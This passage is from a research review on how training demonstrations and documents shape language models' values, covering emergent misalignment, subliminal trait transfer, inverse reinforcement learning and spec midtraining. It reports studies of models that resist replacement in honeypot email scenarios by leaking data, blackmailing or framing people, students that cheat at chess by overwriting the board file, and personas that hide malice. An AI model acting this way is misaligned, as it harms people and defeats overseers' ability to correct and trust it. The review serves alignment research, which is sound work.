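Children in Bandura's experiments could also infer from an act what sort of person would do it. The child who objected that ladies should act like ladies had seen a woman hit a doll and was judging what kind of woman would do that. The children who heard an adult judge stories by intention inferred from a few verdicts what kind of judge the adult was, and judged new stories the same way.

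A child who concludes that an adult is cruel can decide not to become like that adult, whereas a model in supervised fine-tuning learns to play the character it infers. There is a separate dispute about whether the network contains anything besides that character, possibly with aims of its own.

The theory also predicts that a model trained on both praise of honesty and dishonest letters will be hypocritical in other situations, because the most likely author of both is a hypocrite. It might, for example, promise a customer complete candour and then hide a fee. If the model doesn't infer a character, it could instead learn to copy the praise and the dishonesty separately, like the children who watched an adult preach generosity and keep her winnings.

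### Do good examples work as well as bad ones?

Most of this evidence comes from models that learned bad character from bad examples, whereas developers want to know whether good demonstrations produce good character. The worked example suggests that one good demonstration may do much less than one bad one. Suppose the careful, careless and malicious characters would write secure code with probabilities of 0.99, 0.7 and 0.2. If the Assistant writes secure code, the probability that it has the careful character rises only from 0.90 to 0.94, because most characters write secure code most of the time.

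A malicious character that behaves well until people trust it is harder to rule out. If it writes secure code with the same probability as the careful character, 0.99, no number of secure examples will make it less likely relative to the careful character. Demonstrations are most informative when a bad character would probably have acted differently, for example by hiding an embarrassing mistake that nobody else would have found.

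In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tried to give models both good and bad characters. They described each of 11 personas in about ten first-person statements. Three personas concern values most directly: "flourishing", which is candid and puts humanity's interests first; "loving", which cares for all living beings; and "misaligned", which hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. They trained three small assistants, of at most 8 billion parameters each, in two stages. In the first, a larger model answered prompts in character, and they trained each small model to favour those answers over its own. In the second, each small model wrote reflections on its new character and held conversations with itself, and they then trained it on that text.

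Asking a model about its personality is an unreliable test, so the researchers tested which traits it chose to show. They named two, such as pedantic and supportive, and told the model to adopt one without revealing its choice. Another model then judged which trait the answer showed. Across 25,000 such choices, models trained with the loving or flourishing persona came to favour warm or ethical traits and avoid arrogant ones, although the written statements described only the traits the researchers wanted. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving persona. When users told the models to stop role-playing, the trained characters also persisted better than characters created with a prompt.

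Good character can therefore spread beyond the traits that the training describes, which supports the theory. But these tests mostly measure how a model talks. Maiya and colleagues say that their training changes manner more than content. In their example, a user asks where to buy steroids, and the original model and the trained versions all decline, but in tones that vary in how loving, sarcastic or poetic they are. The training also used comparisons between good and worse answers, as well as the model's own reflections, so the results can't show what demonstrations alone would have done.

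One of their standard benchmarks comes closer to conduct. TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions.

| TruthfulQA score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before character training | 45.9% | 54.7% | 43.9% |
| Flourishing persona | 42.9% | 47.9% | 44.5% |
| Loving persona | 45.4% | 47.4% | 46.6% |
| Misaligned persona | 34.1% | 35.6% | 35.8% |

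The misaligned persona made every model much less truthful, but the candid one did not make them clearly more truthful, and it lowered Qwen's score by about seven points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the misaligned persona was told in its statements to mislead people, while candour can't give a model facts it never learned. Still, the comparison gives no sign that learning to sound candid also makes a model more accurate.

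Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a much larger effect from good examples. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted either well or badly. For a fourth, they removed most discussion of AI. They then tested each model's choice between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own.

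| Training text | Bad choices in scenarios like those in the documents | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Here the good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and that effect carried over to scenarios the documents had not covered. One possible reason is that ordinary web text already contains many examples of villainous AI, so a few more add nothing new. The good documents may also have been unusually informative, because they often showed an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it. They described AI behaviour without demonstrating replies, so training on them is closer to training on stories than to SFT.

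The advantage survived post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about malign AI throughout pretraining also chose badly less often than the ordinary one after post-training. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign, but that happened only with some methods that added the documents late.

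A model's choice between two written options is weak evidence of what it would do with access to someone's files, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their test is simple. They also found that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI did not protect it against emergent misalignment. If the documents had firmly established a good character, a few thousand narrow bad examples should have displaced it less easily.

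### How solid is emergent misalignment?

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on parts of the evidence. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round produced emergent misalignment, as the earlier work predicted. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove it, and the second round of risky advice did not seem to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers shortened them to match, the second round did bring the misalignment back, and the safe examples no longer seemed to remove it so quickly.

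Wang and colleagues had also reported that about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Rao and colleagues tested a different model and different data, so they haven't refuted this, but someone should check whether answer length explains it. Their misaligned model also wasn't much more likely to answer openly harmful requests, though a thoroughly malicious character would presumably have done so gladly.

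Even harmless data can produce answers that a grader classes as misaligned. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that this kind of research needs stronger evidence, describes models trained on aesthetic or scatological preferences. The grader classed 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers as misaligned, respectively, close to the 4.0% another group obtained with insecure code. Any unusual training might therefore disturb a model enough to produce a few nasty answers. This explanation fits low rates better than it fits Wang and colleagues' results, in which training on bad advice caused broad misalignment but training on good advice in the same format did not.

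Such percentages also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the rate changes with the judge, the cut-off score and the choice of questions, and a grader can mistake lost ability for changed behaviour. Models with similar overall rates sometimes misbehaved in quite different ways. This is harder to explain if fine-tuning selects a single evil character than if different examples suggest different characters, as Marks and colleagues expect.

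The bird-name result has replicated poorly across models. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) notes that the original researchers found a much weaker effect in an open model than in GPT-4.1, and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B. This may be because larger models know more about who used which names. If so, the theory applies best to capable models, and experiments on small ones will tend to understate the effect.

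A more general worry is that the theory can explain almost any result after the fact. If training on crude jokes makes a model nasty, a proponent can say that crude people tend to be nasty, and if it doesn't, that many crude people are kind. Marks and colleagues discuss a Claude model that, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, said no and then corrected itself. They attribute this to the network trying and failing to portray a consistent character. That may be right, but if strange behaviour can be explained as a failure to portray the character, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

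Predictions made before training are a better test. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and could use them to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. What the model had already learned evidently influenced where the misalignment would appear, as it should if the theory is right. But the prediction would work equally well if the activations represented only the topic of each question and nothing like a character.

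## Values that change when no one demonstrates them

The bad car advice in Wang and colleagues' experiments is visibly wrong, but most training data has no such obvious flaw. Developers collect demonstrations because they are helpful or plentiful, and may never check what opinions the demonstrations convey. Models trained on such data can still come to favour one side of an argument. In some experiments, a model comes to favour something after training only on lists of numbers.

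### Opinions from ordinary chat data

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models answered questions on contested topics during post-training. They drew 550 questions from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. At regular points in training, they had each model answer every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and found 92% agreement.

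Averaging over a topic's questions gives three probabilities, which Bhatia and colleagues treat as the model's value on that topic. They define drift magnitude as the change in one of these probabilities over a phase of training:

$$M_s = v_{\text{end}}(s) - v_{\text{start}}(s)$$

Here *s* is a stance, such as neutral, and *v* is its average probability. Drift time is the fraction of the training phase that passes before the probability enters the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest level it will reach. If the probability of a neutral answer rises from 0.3 to a peak of 0.7 in the first 500 of 5,000 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.4 and the drift time is 0.1.

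The researchers fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, on two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains task-like examples that a model generated. Developers use both to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach opinions.

WildChat and Alpaca nevertheless produced different opinions. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The examples that resembled the test questions differed in the same way, with 72.3% neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca. So the demonstrations did contain the stances, although nobody had chosen the demonstrations for that reason.

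The next stage was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues tried three algorithms (PPO, DPO and SimPO) on two popular datasets, and concluded that this stage changed the models' stances very little. On abortion, the probability of support rose by between 0.05 and 0.11 with one of the datasets. But on climate change it rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, which is more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. SFT may have set most of the stance, but preference training sometimes changed it more than the paper's conclusion suggests.

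Their explanation is that the two responses in a typical pair express much the same values and differ mainly in length, tone or writing style. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO produced a drift of 0.53 towards supporting immigration when they marked the supportive responses as better, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when they marked the opposing ones as better. PPO barely moved the model in either direction, probably because it penalises departures from the model that SFT produced. Preference training can therefore change a stance if the paired responses differ in stance, but with the ordinary datasets it could teach mostly manner.

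### Is a stance a value?

Bhatia and colleagues infer a model's values from its answers to direct questions. As this report uses the term, a value must also show when the wording of the prompt doesn't cue it, and a question about immigration is a very strong cue.

The neutral answers are especially doubtful as evidence of values. GPT-3.5 tended to answer controversial questions by listing considerations on each side. A model trained on its replies may have learned this only as a format, like answering with bullet points, or it may have learned the principle that an assistant shouldn't push users towards its own politics. Its answers would score as neutral in either case.

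Alpaca's supportive answers have a similar problem. Bhatia and colleagues link them to a general tendency for synthetic data to be agreeable, so they may not show that the model favours immigration in particular. Asking each question in both directions would help separate the two explanations. A model that favours immigration should answer yes to admitting more people and no to closing the border, whereas an agreeable one would answer yes to both. A harder test would not mention immigration in the question. For example, researchers could ask the model to summarise a long report on a town's housing and check whether the summary keeps the paragraph on what migrants contributed.

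The shift of 0.38 towards neutrality is better evidence of a change in how the model answers than of a change in what it cares about. The stance of an answer still matters to the reader, whatever caused it.

### A fondness for cats, sent as numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student model trained on a teacher model's output can pick up a trait of the teacher. The researchers tell the teacher, in a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything besides numbers in the right format. The student starts as a copy of the same model but never sees the system prompt. It is trained on the remaining replies with ordinary SFT. When asked about its favourite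 animal, it may then answer "cat".

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model named cats in 9.5% of its answers before training and 39.0% afterwards. They report that Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in Qwen only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

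Two controls count against the idea that the numbers contain a code any careful reader could learn, as 1066 might suggest the Normans. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers within the replies. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same team found the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the numbers meant "owl" in some general way, a capable model from another company should have had a chance of learning it.

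In a follow-up, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found much of the signal in a few positions. In most places, a teacher prompted to love cats and one prompted to love owls would write the same next digit, but occasionally their prompts lead them to write different ones. When the researchers excluded these positions from the student's training, the effect mostly disappeared. Only a model with the same internal connections between animals and digits could be expected to link those digits to the same animal.

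### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start with identical weights. If training changes the teacher's weights slightly, and the student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs, that step also moves the student towards the teacher as a whole.

A simplified version shows why. The change in weights alters the teacher's outputs by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change shows how far the two point the same way:

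$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If their outputs differ, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, even if the outputs have nothing to do with cats. The guarantee no longer holds for a student with different starting weights, because its *J* is different.

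Cloud and colleagues illustrated the idea with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the network outputs for the ten digits and some spare outputs with no task. They trained a teacher on real digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's spare outputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the student is trained on synthetic inputs, such as random noise, and is never given a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs. The student still learns something about recognising digits.

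The theorem covers less than the experiments do. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that holds for the first step and near the shared starting point, whereas real training takes thousands of steps. The theorem also doesn't cover a teacher that has only received a prompt, because its weights are the same as the student's and there is no Δ for the student to move towards. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this case by treating the prompt as roughly equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations, which the student then learns to add to its own.

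*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) offers evidence for something like this. The researchers added a vector to the teacher's activations instead of using a prompt. After the student trained on the teacher's numbers, its activations had shifted in the direction of that vector, mostly at the layers where the researchers had added it.

### An artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Most experiments on open models used LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. It freezes each large matrix of weights and learns a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices *B* and *A*:

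$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank *r* is the width of the narrow matrices, and α is a constant that scales the correction. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, but a rank-8 correction to it has only 64,000 numbers to learn.

Nief and colleagues suspected that this restriction caused subliminal learning. They ran about 10,000 experiments, mostly on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3, with 10,000 number sequences per dataset and ranks from 1 to 512. The effect rose and then fell as the rank increased. For cats, it peaked at rank 8 and had vanished by rank 128. For owls, it peaked at rank 64, where the model named owls in 21.4% of answers, up from 1.3% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. They also found almost no effect in Llama 3.1 at any rank.

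In reply, Morgulis and Hewitt used their steered teachers and obtained transfer in four models when they trained all the weights. Prompted teachers produced transfer in only one of the four, even with LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, returned to the original prompted teachers and found a flaw in the comparison across ranks. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the effect no longer rose and then fell. It was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as rank increased.

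The amount of data mattered too. After training on 25,800 sequences, a student with all its weights free to change named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a rank-1 student. With 500,000 sequences, the unrestricted student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating 10,000 sequences for 40 rounds did not make up for having fewer distinct ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few restrictions and little data can memorise the numbers, whereas more restrictions or more data push it towards a simpler solution, such as a preference for cats.

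So LoRA isn't necessary, but it makes the effect far easier to produce. The 87% is close to a best case, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer among students that still wrote coherently.

The critique's finding that a learned preference can depend on the system prompt has held up better. Qwen's default system prompt tells the model that it is Qwen and that Alibaba Cloud created it. Nief and colleagues' student model that preferred cats was trained with this prompt, and named cats in 39.0% of its answers when tested with it. It named them in 2.6% with no system prompt and in 1.0% with a prompt calling it ChatGPT. When they applied the learned correction only at the word "Qwen", most of the preference returned. Feng and colleagues used the default prompt in both training and testing, so their results don't show whether the preference depends on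 it.

Training with a prompt of pure gibberish also produced a strong preference for eagles, as long as the test included the gibberish too. This is evidence against the idea that the training had changed a character named Qwen. A preference that depends on the wording of an unrelated instruction is more like the driving program's response to the dashboard light than a stable disposition.

### Loving cats, or just thinking of them

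A student model that keeps mentioning cats may have acquired its teacher model's preference for them, or only a tendency to mention them. Earlier studies couldn't separate the two because their teachers always favored the animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) also used teachers whose system prompts instructed them to hate it, and trained each student on 100,000 number sequences.

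| Share of answers that name the trait as a favourite | Teacher loves it | Teacher hates it |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 42% | 39% |
| Owls | 9% | 0% |
| The colour crimson | 65% | 3% |

The original model named a cat 8% of the time when asked which animal it loved. Students of the cat-hating teacher therefore came to "love" cats almost as much as students of the cat-loving one. Asked which animal they hated, two of the three hardly ever named cats, while the third did so in 60% of its answers. The topic passes to students most reliably. The attitude does seem to have come through for owls and crimson, though 9% and 0% are both low.

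Traits also pass imprecisely from teacher to student models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, and Nief and colleagues noticed that students whose teacher preferred wolves often chose the wolverine.

Dubiński and colleagues have stronger evidence that conduct can pass from teacher to student this way. They used a chess task in which the model plays against an engine and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that records the board. They steered a teacher model so that it tried to cheat in every game, then had it write number sequences while steered. Students trained on 100,000 of these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The rate never exceeded 7.3% for students trained on numbers from an unsteered teacher or from teachers steered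 in random directions, so training on number sequences alone doesn't explain the increase.

Cheating at chess is closer to a value than a favourite animal is, because it is something a model does. It is still only one kind of cheating in one game. The numbers had nothing to do with chess, but the students received more information than ordinary demonstrations provide. They learned the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely options at each position in its output, not only the digits it wrote.

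The same researchers did transfer a skill with ordinary SFT. They trained a teacher model to count letters in phrases, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated questions, with anything about spelling or counting removed. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when they restricted both models' training to the attention layers. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions scored 26.6%.

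### Other routes from teacher to student

Some later experiments produced transfer between different families of models, which seems to conflict with the need for a shared starting point. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed on favourable feelings about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin. Ordinary prose has more room for hints than a list of numbers, and Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and models reading this kind of data could often identify the preference. This is probably closer to WildChat, where the content shows the stance but nobody has noticed it.

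A model may acquire a trait without demonstrations. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that a judge model's hidden trait can pass to a student trained only on its own outputs and the judge's scores.

The number experiments fit poorly with the view that a model infers its demonstrator's character. An outside reader can learn nothing about a writer's character from a list of numbers. A defender could reply that a copy of the same network can, because it gives those numbers a slightly higher probability when it plays a cat-lover. But then the inference depends on how one network happens to connect cats with digits, and has little to do with what it learned about people in pretraining. The experiments also fit poorly with the view that demonstrations teach only manner, since the chess students had no manner to copy beyond commas and spaces.

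### What an apprentice has to see

An apprentice can absorb attitudes that a master never puts into words. If the master sighs whenever a certain customer comes in, or takes trouble over seams that nobody will see, the apprentice may come to share those attitudes. They are conveyed by behaviour that the apprentice can see or hear, and that a visitor to the workshop could also notice. The shift that WildChat produced is similar. Thousands of replies took no side, and the model picked up the habit, though nobody had set out to teach it.

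Bandura's account has no equivalent of the number experiments, because a list of numbers contains nothing about cats for a learner to attend to. The effect also requires the two models to have started out the same, whereas people can learn from parents, strangers and characters in films.

This difference affects how developers can check their data. A model that drafts demonstrations may share a base model with the one it teaches. An editor who reads every draft can remove a dishonest letter or a slanted answer about immigration, but not a preference that shows only in which of two equally good words the drafting model tends to choose. To detect that preference, she would have to study the drafting model itself.

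## Whether demonstrations need reasons to pass on values

Suppose the editor removes every dishonest letter from a set of demonstrations, and the drafting model has no hidden preferences to pass on. The remaining demonstrations show an assistant behaving well, but they may not show why. Some researchers think developers should also explain the reasons to the model being trained, either in the demonstrations or in separate documents.

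### Copying the action or inferring the aim

A program can learn from a demonstrator by copying actions or by inferring the aim behind them. Behaviour cloning trains the program to produce whatever action the demonstrator took in each situation. SFT is behaviour cloning with text, where the situation is the prompt and the response so far, and the action is the next token. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same kind of demonstrations to estimate what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, in the form of a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function, and the program looks for behaviour that earns a high total.

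Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for the second approach using the example of motorway driving. Retracing a good driver's path would be useless because the traffic is different every time. But a learner can reuse the way the driver weighs a safe distance against speed, or a favourite lane against too many lane changes. Although Abbeel and Ng can both drive, they doubt they could write these weights down correctly, and it is easier to show someone how to drive. They call their method apprenticeship learning, although the learner only studies recordings and practises in a simulator, without a teacher to correct it.

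In the university lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Martin lists better generalisation as an advantage of the method over behaviour cloning, since a reward function is a short description of what the behaviour is for. A model that inferred that the assistant was protecting people from deception could apply that aim to the builder's letters, even if every demonstration concerned used cars.

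### Why behaviour leaves the aim open

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions under which a given way of behaving would be the best possible. There are always many. Let a policy π be a rule for what to do in each situation. Its value under a reward function *R* is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less:

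$$V_R(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

Here *s_t* is the situation at time *t*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward function fits the demonstrator if no other policy has a higher value than hers. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a value of zero, so the function fits whatever she does. Martin points out that any constant reward has the same defect, and that multiplying a reward function by five doesn't change the behaviour it explains.

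A learner can rule out the zero reward function by requiring that the demonstrator's actions score higher than the alternatives, but many other reward functions still fit. Refusing the car dealer is the best choice whether an assistant values honesty, wants to avoid lawsuits or wants its developer's approval. More demonstrations help only if they include cases where these aims would lead to different actions.

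Abbeel and Ng's method works without settling which reward function is the true one. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit something:

$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s), \qquad V_R(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

Here φ(*s*) lists the features, *w* gives their weights, and μ(π) is how much of each feature the policy produces over time. The algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy it has tried so far by the widest margin. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. It stops when no weights (of total size at most 1) give the demonstrator a margin larger than some small number ε. By that point, a mixture of the policies on the list nearly matches the demonstrator's features, so it earns nearly the same reward whatever her weights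 are:

$$\lvert w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E) \rvert \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The subscript *E* stands for the expert who gave the demonstration. The learner can perform as well as the expert without knowing what she wanted. But it has matched her features only in the environment where it practised. If the roads change, two sets of weights that used to lead to the same driving may lead to different driving, and the learner may have the wrong set.

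In a driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them dangerous. In one style, the driver stayed off the road on the right and came back onto it to hit cars. In another, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, crashing into any in the way. Collisions took up 6% of both of these demonstrations, but the algorithm gave them a weight of 0.108 for the first style and only 0.009 for the second. For the second style, it gave being in the middle lane a weight of 0.813.

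The algorithm had distinguished malice from indifference even though both did the same damage. Abbeel and Ng don't guarantee that the algorithm finds the right weights, but these ones make sense. Unlike SFT, it had the advantage of a short list of features that might matter, supplied by the researchers, and of two drivers who also behaved differently in other respects. Nobody has a comparable list for honesty, and SFT doesn't include a search for the demonstrator's aim. On the persona selection view, a model does something similar when it infers a character, but several characters can fit the same demonstrations. A developer might narrow the choice by telling the model what the aim is.

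### The same cheeses for different reasons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether stating the aim of demonstrations changes what a model learns from them. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave, such as Claude's constitution. Li and colleagues added a stage between pretraining and SFT in which the model trains on many generated documents that discuss the spec. This is a form of synthetic document training, which uses articles or stories about how an AI thinks and acts instead of dialogues that show it acting.

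The researchers' demonstrations showed an assistant stating its preferences in cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is cheap, because it is American or just for its taste. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese demonstrations.

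The model trained on the affordability documents came to prefer cheaper art, transport and fashion. The other model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The demonstrations were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference. Models that trained on the documents without the cheese demonstrations showed the values less strongly.

However, documents about loving America could make a model more pro-American whatever it learns about cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separate this effect from the more interesting one, in which the documents change what the model takes from the demonstrations. If *T* is how strongly a model shows the value, they calculate

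$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{demonstrations only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

A result is positive if documents and demonstrations together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models with both values, and of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. Their Llama model showed a clear combined effect for America but none for affordability. In three models, the America documents produced stronger pro-American sentiment without the cheese demonstrations than with them.

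The replication was approximate, since it ran each version only once and lacked some of the original data and scoring code. It still suggests that the effect varies a good deal between models. The original experiment shows that an explanation can determine which value a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations, but not that it usually will.

### A company email agent

The same method had a much larger effect on conduct. Li and colleagues measured this with a honeypot evaluation, a staged scenario that tests whether a model will use an unethical way to reach its goal when one is available. In the scenario, the model handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

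The spec for this experiment is about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations in which the assistant answered a user in line with the spec. None of them involved running a company's email, as the honeypots did, so the honeypots were out-of-distribution.

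Li and colleagues compared their method with one based on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason in writing about the developer's rules before it answers. Li and colleagues used only its supervised fine-tuning stage, in which the demonstrations include this reasoning. Baines and colleagues later tested the models that Li and colleagues released and got similar figures.

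| Share of honeypots in which the model misbehaved | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training, as reported by Li and colleagues | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |
| Before this training, as remeasured by Baines and colleagues | 67% | 51% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 3% | 11% |

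Baines and colleagues also trained their own versions of Qwen2.5. The model misbehaved in 44% of honeypots after training on the demonstrations alone, and in 6% when it had trained on the documents before the demonstrations. This result is therefore more robust than the one about cheese.

The demonstrations in the comparison already contained reasoning, so the comparison shows that the documents added something to those reasons, not that demonstrations without reasons fail. In both Qwen models, documents followed by demonstrations with no written reasoning also did better than demonstrations with reasoning but no documents. This may be because the documents discuss the spec from many angles, whereas each demonstration gives only the reasons that apply to one user's question.

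The documents' advantage shrank as the researchers increased the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach the same result. But on Qwen3, the largest sets of demonstrations with written reasoning brought misbehaviour close to zero without documents. Enough demonstrations with reasoning may teach what the documents teach, or the honeypots may be too easy to show a remaining difference. Li and colleagues accept that harder tests are needed.

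### More rules or more reasons

A developer could also make its intentions clearer by writing more rules. Those who prefer to give reasons argue that a model which understands the reason for a rule can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't mention. Supporters of more rules reply that values are vague and that a longer list leaves the model less to guess.

Li and colleagues compared three versions of a spec. The first had five rules and no explanations. The second added the reasons for each rule, and the third, which was as long as the second, divided the rules into many more specific ones. They used the same amount of training data for each version. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots.

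Reasons worked better than extra rules at preventing one kind of bad argument, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases after training on the short spec, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. A model that doesn't know a rule's purpose can misapply it, like a clerk who cites patient confidentiality when refusing to tell a patient her own test results. The comparison supports giving reasons, but it doesn't show that a model needs them, since the extra rules also helped.

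### Refusing the bait and explaining why

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report a similar comparison at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three honeypots in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers had Claude generate many scenarios very like these, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused the unethical option. Training on these transcripts reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

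The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt. The most effective instructions described an assistant that opposes deception, admits uncertainty and argues openly against rules it finds unjust while leaving the decision to people. They deleted the instructions before training and again kept only refusals. The new responses contained much more reasoning about the assistant's ethical obligations, and training on them cut misbehaviour to about 3%. As in cognitive apprenticeship, the demonstrations included the thinking behind the work, but SFT gave the model no coaching on its own attempts.

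Even so, these demonstrations closely resembled the test. For a less similar set, the researchers reversed the roles, so that the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid wants automated defences to act without human approval because attackers are exploiting the delay. The assistant declines to choose a new threshold for him, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it.

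| Training data | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | 22% |
| Refusals in similar honeypots, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that improves the users' questions | 2% |
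| Advice, without the step that rewrites the assistant's answers | 19% |

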